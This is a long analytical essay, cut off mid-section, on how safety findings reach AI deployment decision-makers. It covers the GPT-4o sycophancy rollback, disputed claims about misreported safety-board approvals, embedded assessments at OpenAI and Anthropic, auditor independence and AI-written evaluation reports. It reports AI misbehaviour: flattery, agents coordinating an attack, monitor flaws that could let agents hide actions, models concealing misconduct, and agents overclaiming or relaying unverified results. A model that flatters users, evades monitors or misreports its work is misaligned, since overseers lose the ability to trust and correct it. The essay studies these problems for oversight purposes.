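The automated tests looked good and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. But some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None of them explicitly called it sycophantic, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. The decision-makers had to weigh positive figures against a few people's impressions, and they went with the figures.

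OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, something was clearly wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the update could reach many people even in a weekend.

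OpenAI concluded that it should have listened more to its testers and that its measurements had a blind spot. There was also a more specific reason to distrust the A/B test. The update had added a training signal that rewarded the model for answers to which users gave a thumbs-up, and the A/B test then measured, among other things, how often users gave a thumbs-up. A model that had learned to flatter users would therefore do well on the test because of that flaw. So the test wasn't independent evidence of whether the training had worked well, though the testers' unease probably was. It's worth asking whether the same fault could have produced several good figures before letting them outweigh one vague doubt.

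This decision looks easier in hindsight than it was. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine. If "slightly off" was a common reaction, a company that acted on it every time would rarely have released an update.

The most important change OpenAI promised was to treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a rough proxy or a tester's judgment and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish the known limitations of even minor updates.

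OpenAI conceded that it had reviewed general behaviour less strictly than the dangers in its safety framework. Its promise to block launches gives testers' doubts a formal place in the decision for the first time. But the company did not say how many testers must object or who judges whether their doubts are serious enough, so an executive with a launch date to meet could still dismiss them.

### Did the safety board approve it?

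Even a committee's sign-off may be misreported, although it should be easier to pass on than a test result because the committee either gave it or didn't. Several former directors and executives of OpenAI say that Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave colleagues a false or incomplete account of what had gone through the safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Altman denies being dishonest, and no court has decided who is right.

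In the earliest episode, in late 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relays a similar account by Ronan Farrow of The New Yorker, in which Toner asked for the paperwork and found no approval for the most controversial features. The two versions agree, but both may come from Toner, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

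Around the same time, Microsoft made an early version of the model available in India before the joint board had completed its review. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes The New Yorker's account of how a director, Tasha McCauley, found out. As she left a meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing the directors. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the launch was one of the warning signs that led the directors to briefly fire Altman in November 2023.

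This complaint is about silence rather than a false statement, and the accounts differ on what Altman did. thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, writes that Altman allowed Microsoft to go ahead. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says only that he failed to tell the directors afterwards. Even this weaker charge would matter for the reporting channel, because the directors learned about a missed safety review by chance.

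The evidence is strongest for the third episode, which concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model. In sworn video testimony heard in May 2026 during *Musk v. Altman*, Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the episode, said Altman had told her that the legal department had cleared the model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. According to thezvi's account, which draws on Hagey, OpenAI's head lawyer also denied having said the model was cleared.

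Musk's lawyer went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra. Murati's answer doesn't establish that, since it concerns what Altman told her, not what reviews took place. Even thezvi, who thinks Altman deserved to lose his job, considers the idea of skipping the joint board for this model "not crazy", but he objects to Altman misquoting OpenAI's lawyer.

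SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Altman replied in general terms under cross-examination, denying that he had fostered a "toxic culture of lying" and calling himself honest and trustworthy. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI could also point to the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's firing for the new directors and found in 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm's full findings were never made public, which thezvi holds against them.

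The trial also didn't settle whether Altman had misled anyone about safety reviews, because the jury found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #73*). Musk has said he intends to appeal.

The witnesses have interests of their own. Toner and McCauley helped fire Altman and have that decision to defend, and Murati now runs a rival company. But Murati testified under penalty of perjury, and her testimony fits a broader complaint, quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, that Altman would tell one person one thing and "completely the opposite to another person". People at OpenAI probably received wrong information about approvals at least once. It is much less certain that Altman meant to deceive them. An executive could hear "that's probably fine" from a lawyer and repeat it as "legal cleared it" without meaning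 to mislead anyone.

In the dispute over GPT-4's enhancements, the directors had apparently heard about the safety board's approvals from the chief executive, who wanted to ship the product, instead of from the safety board, which was supposed to check it. The safety board could have told them in one sentence what it had approved. Asking for the record seems to have been enough to show that what the directors had been told differed from the actual approvals.

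### Why people hold back bad news

Nobody seems to have measured how often staff at AI companies soften what they tell their superiors. Researchers have studied the same habit in ordinary software projects, where managers also have to tell executives whether something is ready.

*The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007) surveyed project managers about why, how often and how strongly they biased their status reports. The managers' answers implied that 60% of reports were biased, with optimistic bias twice as common as pessimistic bias. Out of 100 reports, about 40 would make the project look better than the manager believed it was, 20 would make it look worse, and 40 would match the manager's belief.

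The manager may also be wrong about how the project is going. Snow and colleagues put their survey results into a mathematical model that allowed for both honest misjudgment and deliberate slant. They estimated that only 10% to 15% of the biased reports described the project accurately, and that these did so by accident, when a manager's deliberate pessimism cancelled out an overly optimistic view of the project.

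They also found no significant difference between high-risk and low-risk projects in how often managers slanted their reports or in which direction, so the study provides no evidence that people become more candid as the stakes rise.

The numbers come from managers' descriptions of their own behaviour, and they may not admit or remember how much they shade the truth. Software managers also report on their own work, which gives them a motive to make it look better. A team that evaluates AI models reports on a model somebody else built, so it may find bad news easier to deliver, but its members still work for the company that wants to sell the model. I would not apply the 60% figure to AI companies, but their reports are probably biased in the same direction.

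In *Selective Status Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, Iacovou, Thompson and Smith (2009) surveyed project managers about the executives they reported to. How selectively managers reported was related to the executive's power, the quality of the executive's communication and the manager's trust in the executive. Optimistic slanting was associated with worse project performance, but pessimistic slanting was not. Since this was a survey, optimistic reports may have harmed projects, troubled projects may have led managers to report optimistically, or both.

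Bad news can also get lost when everybody is trying to pass it on. In January 2003, insulating foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers assessed the damage and presented their analysis on slides. According to the title of one slide, test data indicated "conservatism", suggesting that the engineers' method erred on the safe side. Small type near the bottom gave the volume of foam in the tests as 3 cubic inches and the estimated volume of the piece that hit the wing as 1,920 cubic inches. That piece was 640 times larger than anything in the tests, so the tests provided very little evidence about the damage it could do. Columbia broke up on its return and all seven astronauts died.

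The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reproduced the slide in its report and said it was easy to see how a senior manager could read it without realising that lives were at stake. It criticised NASA's "endemic use of PowerPoint briefing slides instead of technical papers". The board observed that as an analysis moves from engineers to middle managers to senior leaders, each level filters out some of the explanation and supporting evidence.

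The slide was far from the only failure. NASA's managers had also turned down engineers' requests for photographs of the wing in orbit, and the board blamed the agency's culture as much as any document. But the slide shows how a report can distort findings without dishonesty. Its numbers were all visible, but the reassuring point was in the title, and the fact that undermined it was in a sub-point that a busy reader would skip.

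### How much can a biased adviser get across?

A sensible executive knows that advisers have their own preferences and discounts what they say. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found that when both sides take this into account, a biased adviser can still convey some information, but only in broad categories.

In a version for a safety decision, a model's true safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An adviser knows the number and an executive doesn't. The executive chooses how widely to deploy the model, from 0 to 1, and wants the choice to match the true safety. The adviser favours deployment slightly more and wants a choice 1/20 higher. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the choice and the one they wanted. The adviser can't prove anything, and the executive knows about the bias.

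Exact reports can't be reliable under these conditions. If the executive believed them, an adviser whose true figure was 0.60 would report 0.65. The executive would expect this and subtract 0.05, so the adviser would add more, and the numbers would soon be meaningless. Grades can be reliable because moving up a grade changes the decision by a lot, and an adviser who wants to exaggerate only slightly may prefer to report the true grade.

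The cut-offs between the grades follow in five steps.

1. An executive who hears a grade knows only that the true value is somewhere in that grade's range. Since all values are equally likely, the best choice is the middle of the range.
2. An adviser whose model sits exactly on a cut-off must be indifferent between the two neighbouring grades. Otherwise, advisers with models just to one side of the cut-off would also prefer the other grade, and the cut-off would move. So the adviser's ideal choice, 1/20 above the cut-off, has to lie exactly halfway between the middles of the two ranges.
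3. Call the cut-off *c*, the width of the range below it *w* and the width of the range above it *v*. The two middles are *c* − *w*/2 and *c* + *v*/2, and the point halfway between them is *c* + (*v* − *w*)/4. Setting this equal to *c* + 1/20 gives *v* = *w* + 1/5. Every grade must be 1/5 wider than the one below it.
4. With three grades, the widths are *w*, *w* + 1/5 and *w* + 2/5. They have to add up to 1, so 3*w* + 3/5 = 1 and *w* = 2/15. The first cut-off is 2/15, and the second is 2/15 + 5/15 = 7/15.
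5. With four grades, the widths would add up to 4*w* + 6/5. That is more than 1 even if the lowest grade has no width at all, so a fourth grade is impossible.

| Grade | True safety | Executive's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 2/15 (0.13) | 1/15 (0.07) |
| Middle | 2/15 to 7/15 (0.47) | 3/10 (0.30) |
| High | 7/15 to 1 | 11/15 (0.73) |

The adviser can convey at most three grades to the executive. They could also end up with fewer, or with none if the executive ignores the adviser.

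The grades cover very unequal ranges. "Low" covers a narrow band, while "High" covers more than half of the scale, so a mediocre model can get the same grade as an excellent one. When an adviser wants to deploy, their bad news is precise because it goes against their interest, but their good news is vague even if they are sincere. If the adviser leaned towards caution instead, the pattern would reverse, and "very safe" would be the informative grade.

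With a bias of only 1/20, the executive's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 0.13. If the executive let the adviser decide, the error would always be 0.05. In this example, then, an executive who makes the decision does worse than one who hands it over to a mildly biased expert. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Wouter Dessein, 2002) showed that this holds more generally when the bias is small enough. I wouldn't take it as advice for an AI company, where nobody can be sure how large the bias is, but it shows how much a loss of trust can worsen decisions.

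The model fits a company best where the report is a judgment that nobody can verify in time, such as "the remaining risk is acceptable" or "the team is comfortable with this release". It fits less well when the only choice is whether to release, because an adviser can then give a credible yes or no in most cases, and the bias matters only for AI models close to the release threshold. The model also assumes an executive who wants the truth. If the executive is keener to release than the staff are, the staff may shade their reports out of fear or a wish to please, motives that Crawford and Sobel's adviser does not have. Duties to report and protections for those who do are meant to address that problem.

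The biggest difference is that people can check much of what an evaluation team reports. Transcripts back up the scores, so an adviser who claims a false score risks getting caught. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) explores the case in which an adviser can withhold evidence but can't fake it. A sceptical executive then assumes that a missing result is a bad one, so anyone with a decent result shows it. This makes the results still withheld look even worse, which leads more advisers to disclose theirs, until an adviser gains nothing by hiding anything but the very worst result.

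That reasoning works only if the executive knows that a result is missing. If a team runs a danger test ten times and reports a single score of 42%, an executive who thinks there was only one run has no reason to ask about the other nine.

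## What can be lost between an outside evaluator and the decision?

An outside evaluator can ask about test runs that a report leaves out. Its staff don't work for the developer, and its findings can reach the public as well as the developer's executives. But the developer owns the model, the logs and the offices, so the evaluator sees only what the developer agrees to show.

Developers can shape an outside evaluator's findings before and after the tests. Beforehand, they negotiate the scope, access, time and any payment. Afterward, they read the draft, ask for deletions and decide which of their own people get the full version. They have legitimate reasons for much of this, since an evaluator may come across trade secrets or details that would help attackers. But readers usually can't tell whether a deletion protected sensitive information or spared the company embarrassment.

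### Scope, access and time

Most outside evaluators test models through an API, which lets them send prompts to a model remotely and receive its answers. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a version without the usual safety restrictions, the model's raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misconduct was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But if the next model behaved better, METR might not know whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or the model had learned to hide it. METR thinks finding out would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

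Embedded assessments are supposed to provide such access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes them as evaluations in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, typically while working in its offices. On-site inspection is already common in banking, nuclear power and meat production.

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The fact that one person could do this so quickly is a good argument for giving outsiders access. It also suggests that the systems METR didn't examine may have undiscovered weaknesses.

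The Hugging Face investigation was closer to an audit after an accident. After the July attack by OpenAI's agents, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI to find out what the agents had done and why. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). As Charnock and colleagues note, the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also far more material than three people could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they considered less reliable than human researchers.

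The investigators' August report still found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The limits on access do little to undermine this finding, because messages in which agents coordinate an attack are evidence of coordination however investigators obtained them. The limits matter more for questions about what caused the attack and what else happened. Investigators who can't query a model can't rerun the same situation with different instructions to see whether the model behaves differently. And if they depend on the company to extract data, they can't easily check that the extract is complete.

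Limited time also weakens reassuring findings. Suppose one in every 1,000 transcripts contains a serious problem and an evaluator has time to read 300, chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one problem is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. If the evaluator could read 3,000, the chance would be 95%. The evaluator could write "we found nothing" in either case, but it would be weak evidence after 300 transcripts and fairly strong evidence after 3,000. Neither percentage applies if the developer picks the transcripts, because the developer could leave out the bad ones, deliberately or not.

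METR and Redwood also each had one researcher review OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them and they could use only devices that stayed on the premises. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide many of their actions from the monitors.

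OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a larger programme with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is to examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect it. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is to judge how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is to help monitor and debug training.

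| Engagement | Size | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Remote testing | OpenAI could block conclusions based on non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic | One person, three weeks | Covered only some of the monitoring systems |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | Three people, six days on site | No querying of the model involved, no direct access to infrastructure data |
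| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Two people, three weeks | Public gets a broad summary, without notice of redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | OpenAI selects the staff they can talk to, and the two sides dispute the scope |
| METR at OpenAI, first phase | One training run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | No public results on internal-only models |
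| Goodfire at OpenAI | Continuing collaboration | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

### Who gets the full report?

The people who decide on deployment may see material redacted from the public report, so what the company's leaders learn from each engagement is worth considering separately from what the public learns.

METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI's communications and legal staff would check its post on GPT-5.6 Sol for confidential material and leave its judgments about risk alone. METR says the review did not lead it to change any conclusions or soften its tone. But it also acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

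METR's account is credible, and the published post contains unflattering material about cheating and concealment. But METR's overall conclusion about risk was reassuring, so OpenAI had little reason to invoke its legal right. The informal understanding would be harder to keep to if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release and the supporting evidence was confidential.

The monitoring review shows a much larger gap between the two audiences. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. They had assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or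 before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it during the review. Readers of the October summary could learn about flaws in the earlier system but would have to trust OpenAI about the current one.

OpenAI's decision-makers were in a better position if the report reached them. The Straits Times reports that "OpenAI" received all 61 pages, which doesn't show whether any executive read them. The team responsible for the monitors could have kept the full report and sent executives a one-paragraph summary, and it would have had an obvious reason to emphasize the fixes over the flaws.

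Transluce's agreement deals with this problem by naming OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee as the recipient of the complete, unredacted findings. The public version will be narrower. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

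The ban on publishing results about internal models could make a report misleading even if every sentence in it were true. Suppose Transluce found that OpenAI's tests caught deception reliably in a released model but missed it in a more capable internal one. The committee would see both results, but the public would see only the reassuring one. Transluce may say whether OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions, which should at least warn readers, although they wouldn't know what had been left out. It will also publish which access requests OpenAI granted or refused. A refusal can be informative, particularly if the evaluator explains which question it left unanswered.

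Apollo negotiated similar rights. OpenAI can redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights an essential part of the pilot.

Apollo has a harder time using what employees say. thezvi quotes its terms, under which Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is sensible because an engineer may be mistaken or may repeat a rumour, but it also gives the company under assessment a say in which testimony Apollo can publish. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers still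 won't know what the employee said.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, state whether any redaction was material to its conclusions, and publish a detailed report at least quarterly. The developer would then publish which recommendations it planned to adopt and report on its progress. Apollo's and Transluce's right to explain the effect of redactions is close to this standard. The monitoring review fell well short of it, and METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

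### Is this "employee-like" access?

On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access", following a similar commitment by Anthropic. Critics say the November agreements don't fulfil this pledge.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk only to staff OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which would make it hard for an employee to raise a concern about a safety test in confidence.

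Access to informal messages matters because early warnings often don't appear in a report. When an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating between test environments in May, it didn't yet know this was important. An assessor who has to request documents by name is unlikely to ask for the record of something nobody has recognised as a problem. Employees can also tell outsiders which questions to ask and, as Von Arx put it, "help you find your blind spots."

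thezvi makes a different complaint, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as the main job of an embedded evaluator. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also consider the terms a retreat from Altman's pledge. He nonetheless welcomes the programme, since OpenAI chose credible partners for useful work and nobody forced it to.

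OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says its procedures balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the assessors get deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. They can also ask to speak to staff whom OpenAI hasn't already approved. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that OpenAI presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September.

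The concern about confidentiality is reasonable. METR worked inside Anthropic in March and inside OpenAI in July, so even a scrupulous evaluator could carry knowledge from one competitor to the other. Access to Slack would also expose it to a great deal of material unrelated to safety. These risks are a reason to vet and supervise assessors and to require a waiting period before they can join a rival, which would let OpenAI grant broad access with less risk. They are a much weaker reason to make employees go through the company before they can talk to an assessor.

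The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise so far. Transluce states that its access isn't comparable to "employee-like" access, and OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, goes further, arguing that an assessment can't be truly independent if the company has the final say on so much of it. This standard would also disqualify most of the outside evaluations that AI companies have allowed, so it is more useful to ask whether the assessors can answer the questions they set out to answer.

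Apollo now doubts that it can. Its team of six was to spend four months on four questions: whether training rewards subversion (working against the company's safeguards), whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation.

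It's difficult to judge from outside who is right. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the published terms already limited Apollo to agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI may be reading those limits more strictly than Apollo expected. If Meinke is right, though, the size of the team is a poor guide to how much the assessment can show. Six people working for four months put in about 500 working days, but they couldn't learn what a model did during internal use if their access stopped at training. The right to publish the assessment's limitations now matters a great deal to Apollo, because readers would be much less likely to mistake an inconclusive report for a pass if it explained why it was inconclusive.

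### AI Assurance Levels

A company can call almost any of these engagements an "independent assessment", and executives or customers who hear the phrase may assume far more checking than took place. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to carry one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence the audit supports.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. This is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier developers generally. AAL-2, the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the organisation. Auditors would take even less on trust at AAL-3 and AAL-4, and at AAL-4 they could rule out deception, but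 neither level is feasible yet.

METR's remote evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol looks like AAL-1, since METR relied on OpenAI for some of the benchmark scores and incident reports behind its conclusions. The November engagements are harder to place because they offer deeper access than a remote test, but each covers a small part of the company, and AAL-2 calls for both breadth and depth. An assessor could examine one training run in detail without learning whether the company's executives follow its safety framework. If audits start to carry levels, the level should always be reported with the audit's scope. Otherwise, companies will be tempted to earn a high level on a narrow question and advertise it without mentioning the scope.

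The levels also help decision-makers inside the company. A board considering a product with modest risks might accept AAL-1, but if the main argument for releasing a dangerous model is the developer's own account of its safeguards, an audit that takes that account on trust adds little. Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would probably get more work and influence if companies adopted the paper's proposals. That's a reason for some caution about how much auditing they recommend, though the distinction between checking a claim and accepting it is still valid.

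### When the developer chooses the evaluator

Evaluators may also hold back because they depend on the developer. METR takes no money from the major AI companies. Transluce is accepting no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides workspace. OpenAI also reviews which Transluce employees may take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

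Goodfire has a closer relationship with OpenAI. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but criticizing a possible buyer is awkward, and Goodfire's work may be closer to consulting than to auditing.

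Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a large consulting company, raised a more familiar objection about conflicts of interest. In December 2025, the two companies had announced a partnership to help businesses adopt Claude and to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it. A damaging report about Anthropic could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one partner and has far more staff than a nonprofit like METR, but it still has an incentive to be gentle. Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships and for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Disclosure alone wouldn't do much here, since the partnership is already public.

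The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to commission yearly pollution audits for the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative on 473 plants over two years. They left about half of the plants, chosen at random, under the existing system and made several changes for the rest:

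- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants couldn't pick a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so auditors' income no longer depended on pleasing a plant.
- They sent independent staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, they also tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. The reforms made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant's reading met the standard. Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

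The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to who chooses them, who pays them and whether anyone checks their work, but it doesn't justify expecting the same 80% improvement in AI. Evaluators such as METR and Transluce are nonprofits with reputations for candour, and nothing suggests that their reports are as corrupt as the old Gujarat audits. They don't depend on developers for fees, but they do need access, which a developer can refuse next time. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, and the details aren't final. An evaluator in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

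Central payment would therefore solve only part of the problem in AI. A closer equivalent would be guaranteed access that didn't depend on the developer's goodwill. Random assignment would also be difficult. Gujarat had many auditors who could all take the same standard measurements, but few organisations can assess a frontier model, and they specialise in different things.

Back-checks look easier to copy. A second team could rerun or reread a random sample of an evaluator's tests or transcripts and compare results. This would work well for test scores but much less well for a judgment such as "the safeguards are adequate", on which two honest experts might disagree. Someone would also have to act on the discrepancies. In Gujarat the reports went to a regulator with the power to punish polluters, while most assessments inside AI companies are still voluntary.

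### Where can an evaluator take a serious finding?

An evaluator may find something dangerous, tell its contact at the company and get no response. Charnock and colleagues describe four possible arrangements for this situation, ranging from no formal procedure to escalation to a government body.

Without a formal procedure for escalating a finding, the evaluator relies on their contact to act on it. That may be enough for a small bug the contact can fix. But if the contact disagrees with the finding or fears a delay, the evaluator must either drop the matter or go to someone more senior without any agreed right to do so. Going public could break the confidentiality agreement and end the evaluator's access.

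The developer could instead name a senior employee who must review the findings and oversee the response. Charnock and colleagues recommend this for all embedded assessments. The evaluator then has a contact who knows the systems and can order a repair quickly, and the company can less easily claim later that nobody was responsible. But this person still works for the chief executive and may have approved the safeguards the evaluator is criticising.

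Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Directors can in principle overrule executives, but they're part-time and may need the executives' help to understand a technical finding, which gives the people being criticized a chance to explain it away. An evaluator who can brief directors in person, without executives present, is more likely to make them understand the finding than one who can only send a report.

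Transluce has part of this arrangement. It first raises disputes about access, redactions or other conditions with its contact at OpenAI, and can then take them to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that isn't enough, it can raise concerns with the committee directly. These terms mainly cover how the assessment is conducted, and Transluce's announcement describes no faster route for an urgent danger. The committee will receive the full findings, but Transluce shouldn't have to wait until the end of a six-week pilot to report a broken safeguard it discovers in the second week.

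A government body is the only one of the four destinations outside the company's control. Charnock and colleagues would use it for particularly serious or unresolved concerns after other mechanisms have failed, and expect it to become more important as embedded assessments mature. Its usefulness depends on the law, because an agency with no power to stop a deployment can only ask the company to reconsider. Officials may also lack the expertise to judge the finding, or take so long that the company deploys before they respond. And a developer that expects its evaluators to report to the government may give them less access, unless the law requires it.

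## What happens when AI systems write the evaluation reports?

An evaluator can escalate a finding only after somebody has noticed it, and people now leave much of that work to AI. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, had too much to read, so they relied partly on AI agents. Developers face the same problem with every new model, because one evaluation can produce a thousand transcripts. AI systems could read them overnight, summarise them and write the report.

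### A pipeline that nobody has to read

Suppose a developer saves a new checkpoint on Friday evening and wants a safety report by Monday. It could automate the whole reporting channel up to the decision:

1. An agent launches the runs. It loads the checkpoint, picks the settings and restarts any run that crashes.
2. A judge model, which is an AI model that scores another model's transcripts, reads each one and marks it as, say, a success, a refusal or an attempt at sabotage.
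3. A third model summarises the scores, picks out examples and suggests explanations for anything odd.
4. A fourth model drafts the report, with tables, conclusions and a recommendation.
5. A dashboard displays the headline score, or a rule acts on it. A low score on a danger test might open the model to the company's own staff, while a high one might start longer tests and alert the safety committee.

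An executive could receive a well-written twenty-page report about transcripts that no human has opened. After one model scores the transcripts, each later model works from another model's output, so a mistaken score looks like established data two steps later.

According to published documents, automation comes first, with OpenAI running automated tests and METR using AI models to flag suspicious runs, and people make the final deployment decisions. The documents give less detail about the steps in between. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI prepare the internal reports, but it is unclear how much of the text a model writes.

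Companies don't always mention a model's part in their work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, saving researchers several weeks. The 81-page system card didn't mention this.

Developers know that their models misreport work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's system cards, which measure false claims of completion. According to the card for Claude Opus 5, the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A subagent is an agent that does part of a job for another agent, so this weakness would matter wherever one model in the pipeline reports on another's work. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the misbehaviours it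 found in coding work.

### Did the agent do the work it reports?

Nobody seems to have published a test of AI-written safety reports for executives. The evidence on whether agents' reports match their work comes mostly from code reviews, document reviews and research papers.

Smyth and colleagues ran the tests that come closest to reading transcripts for a release decision. They asked agents running on twelve models to review collections of 100 to 519 files and write a one-page brief. One task was a security audit of a billing service, and another was a decision on whether to release a payments service. Each of the main commercial models could take in any one of the collections whole. The researchers also asked the agents to explain how they had scoped the review.

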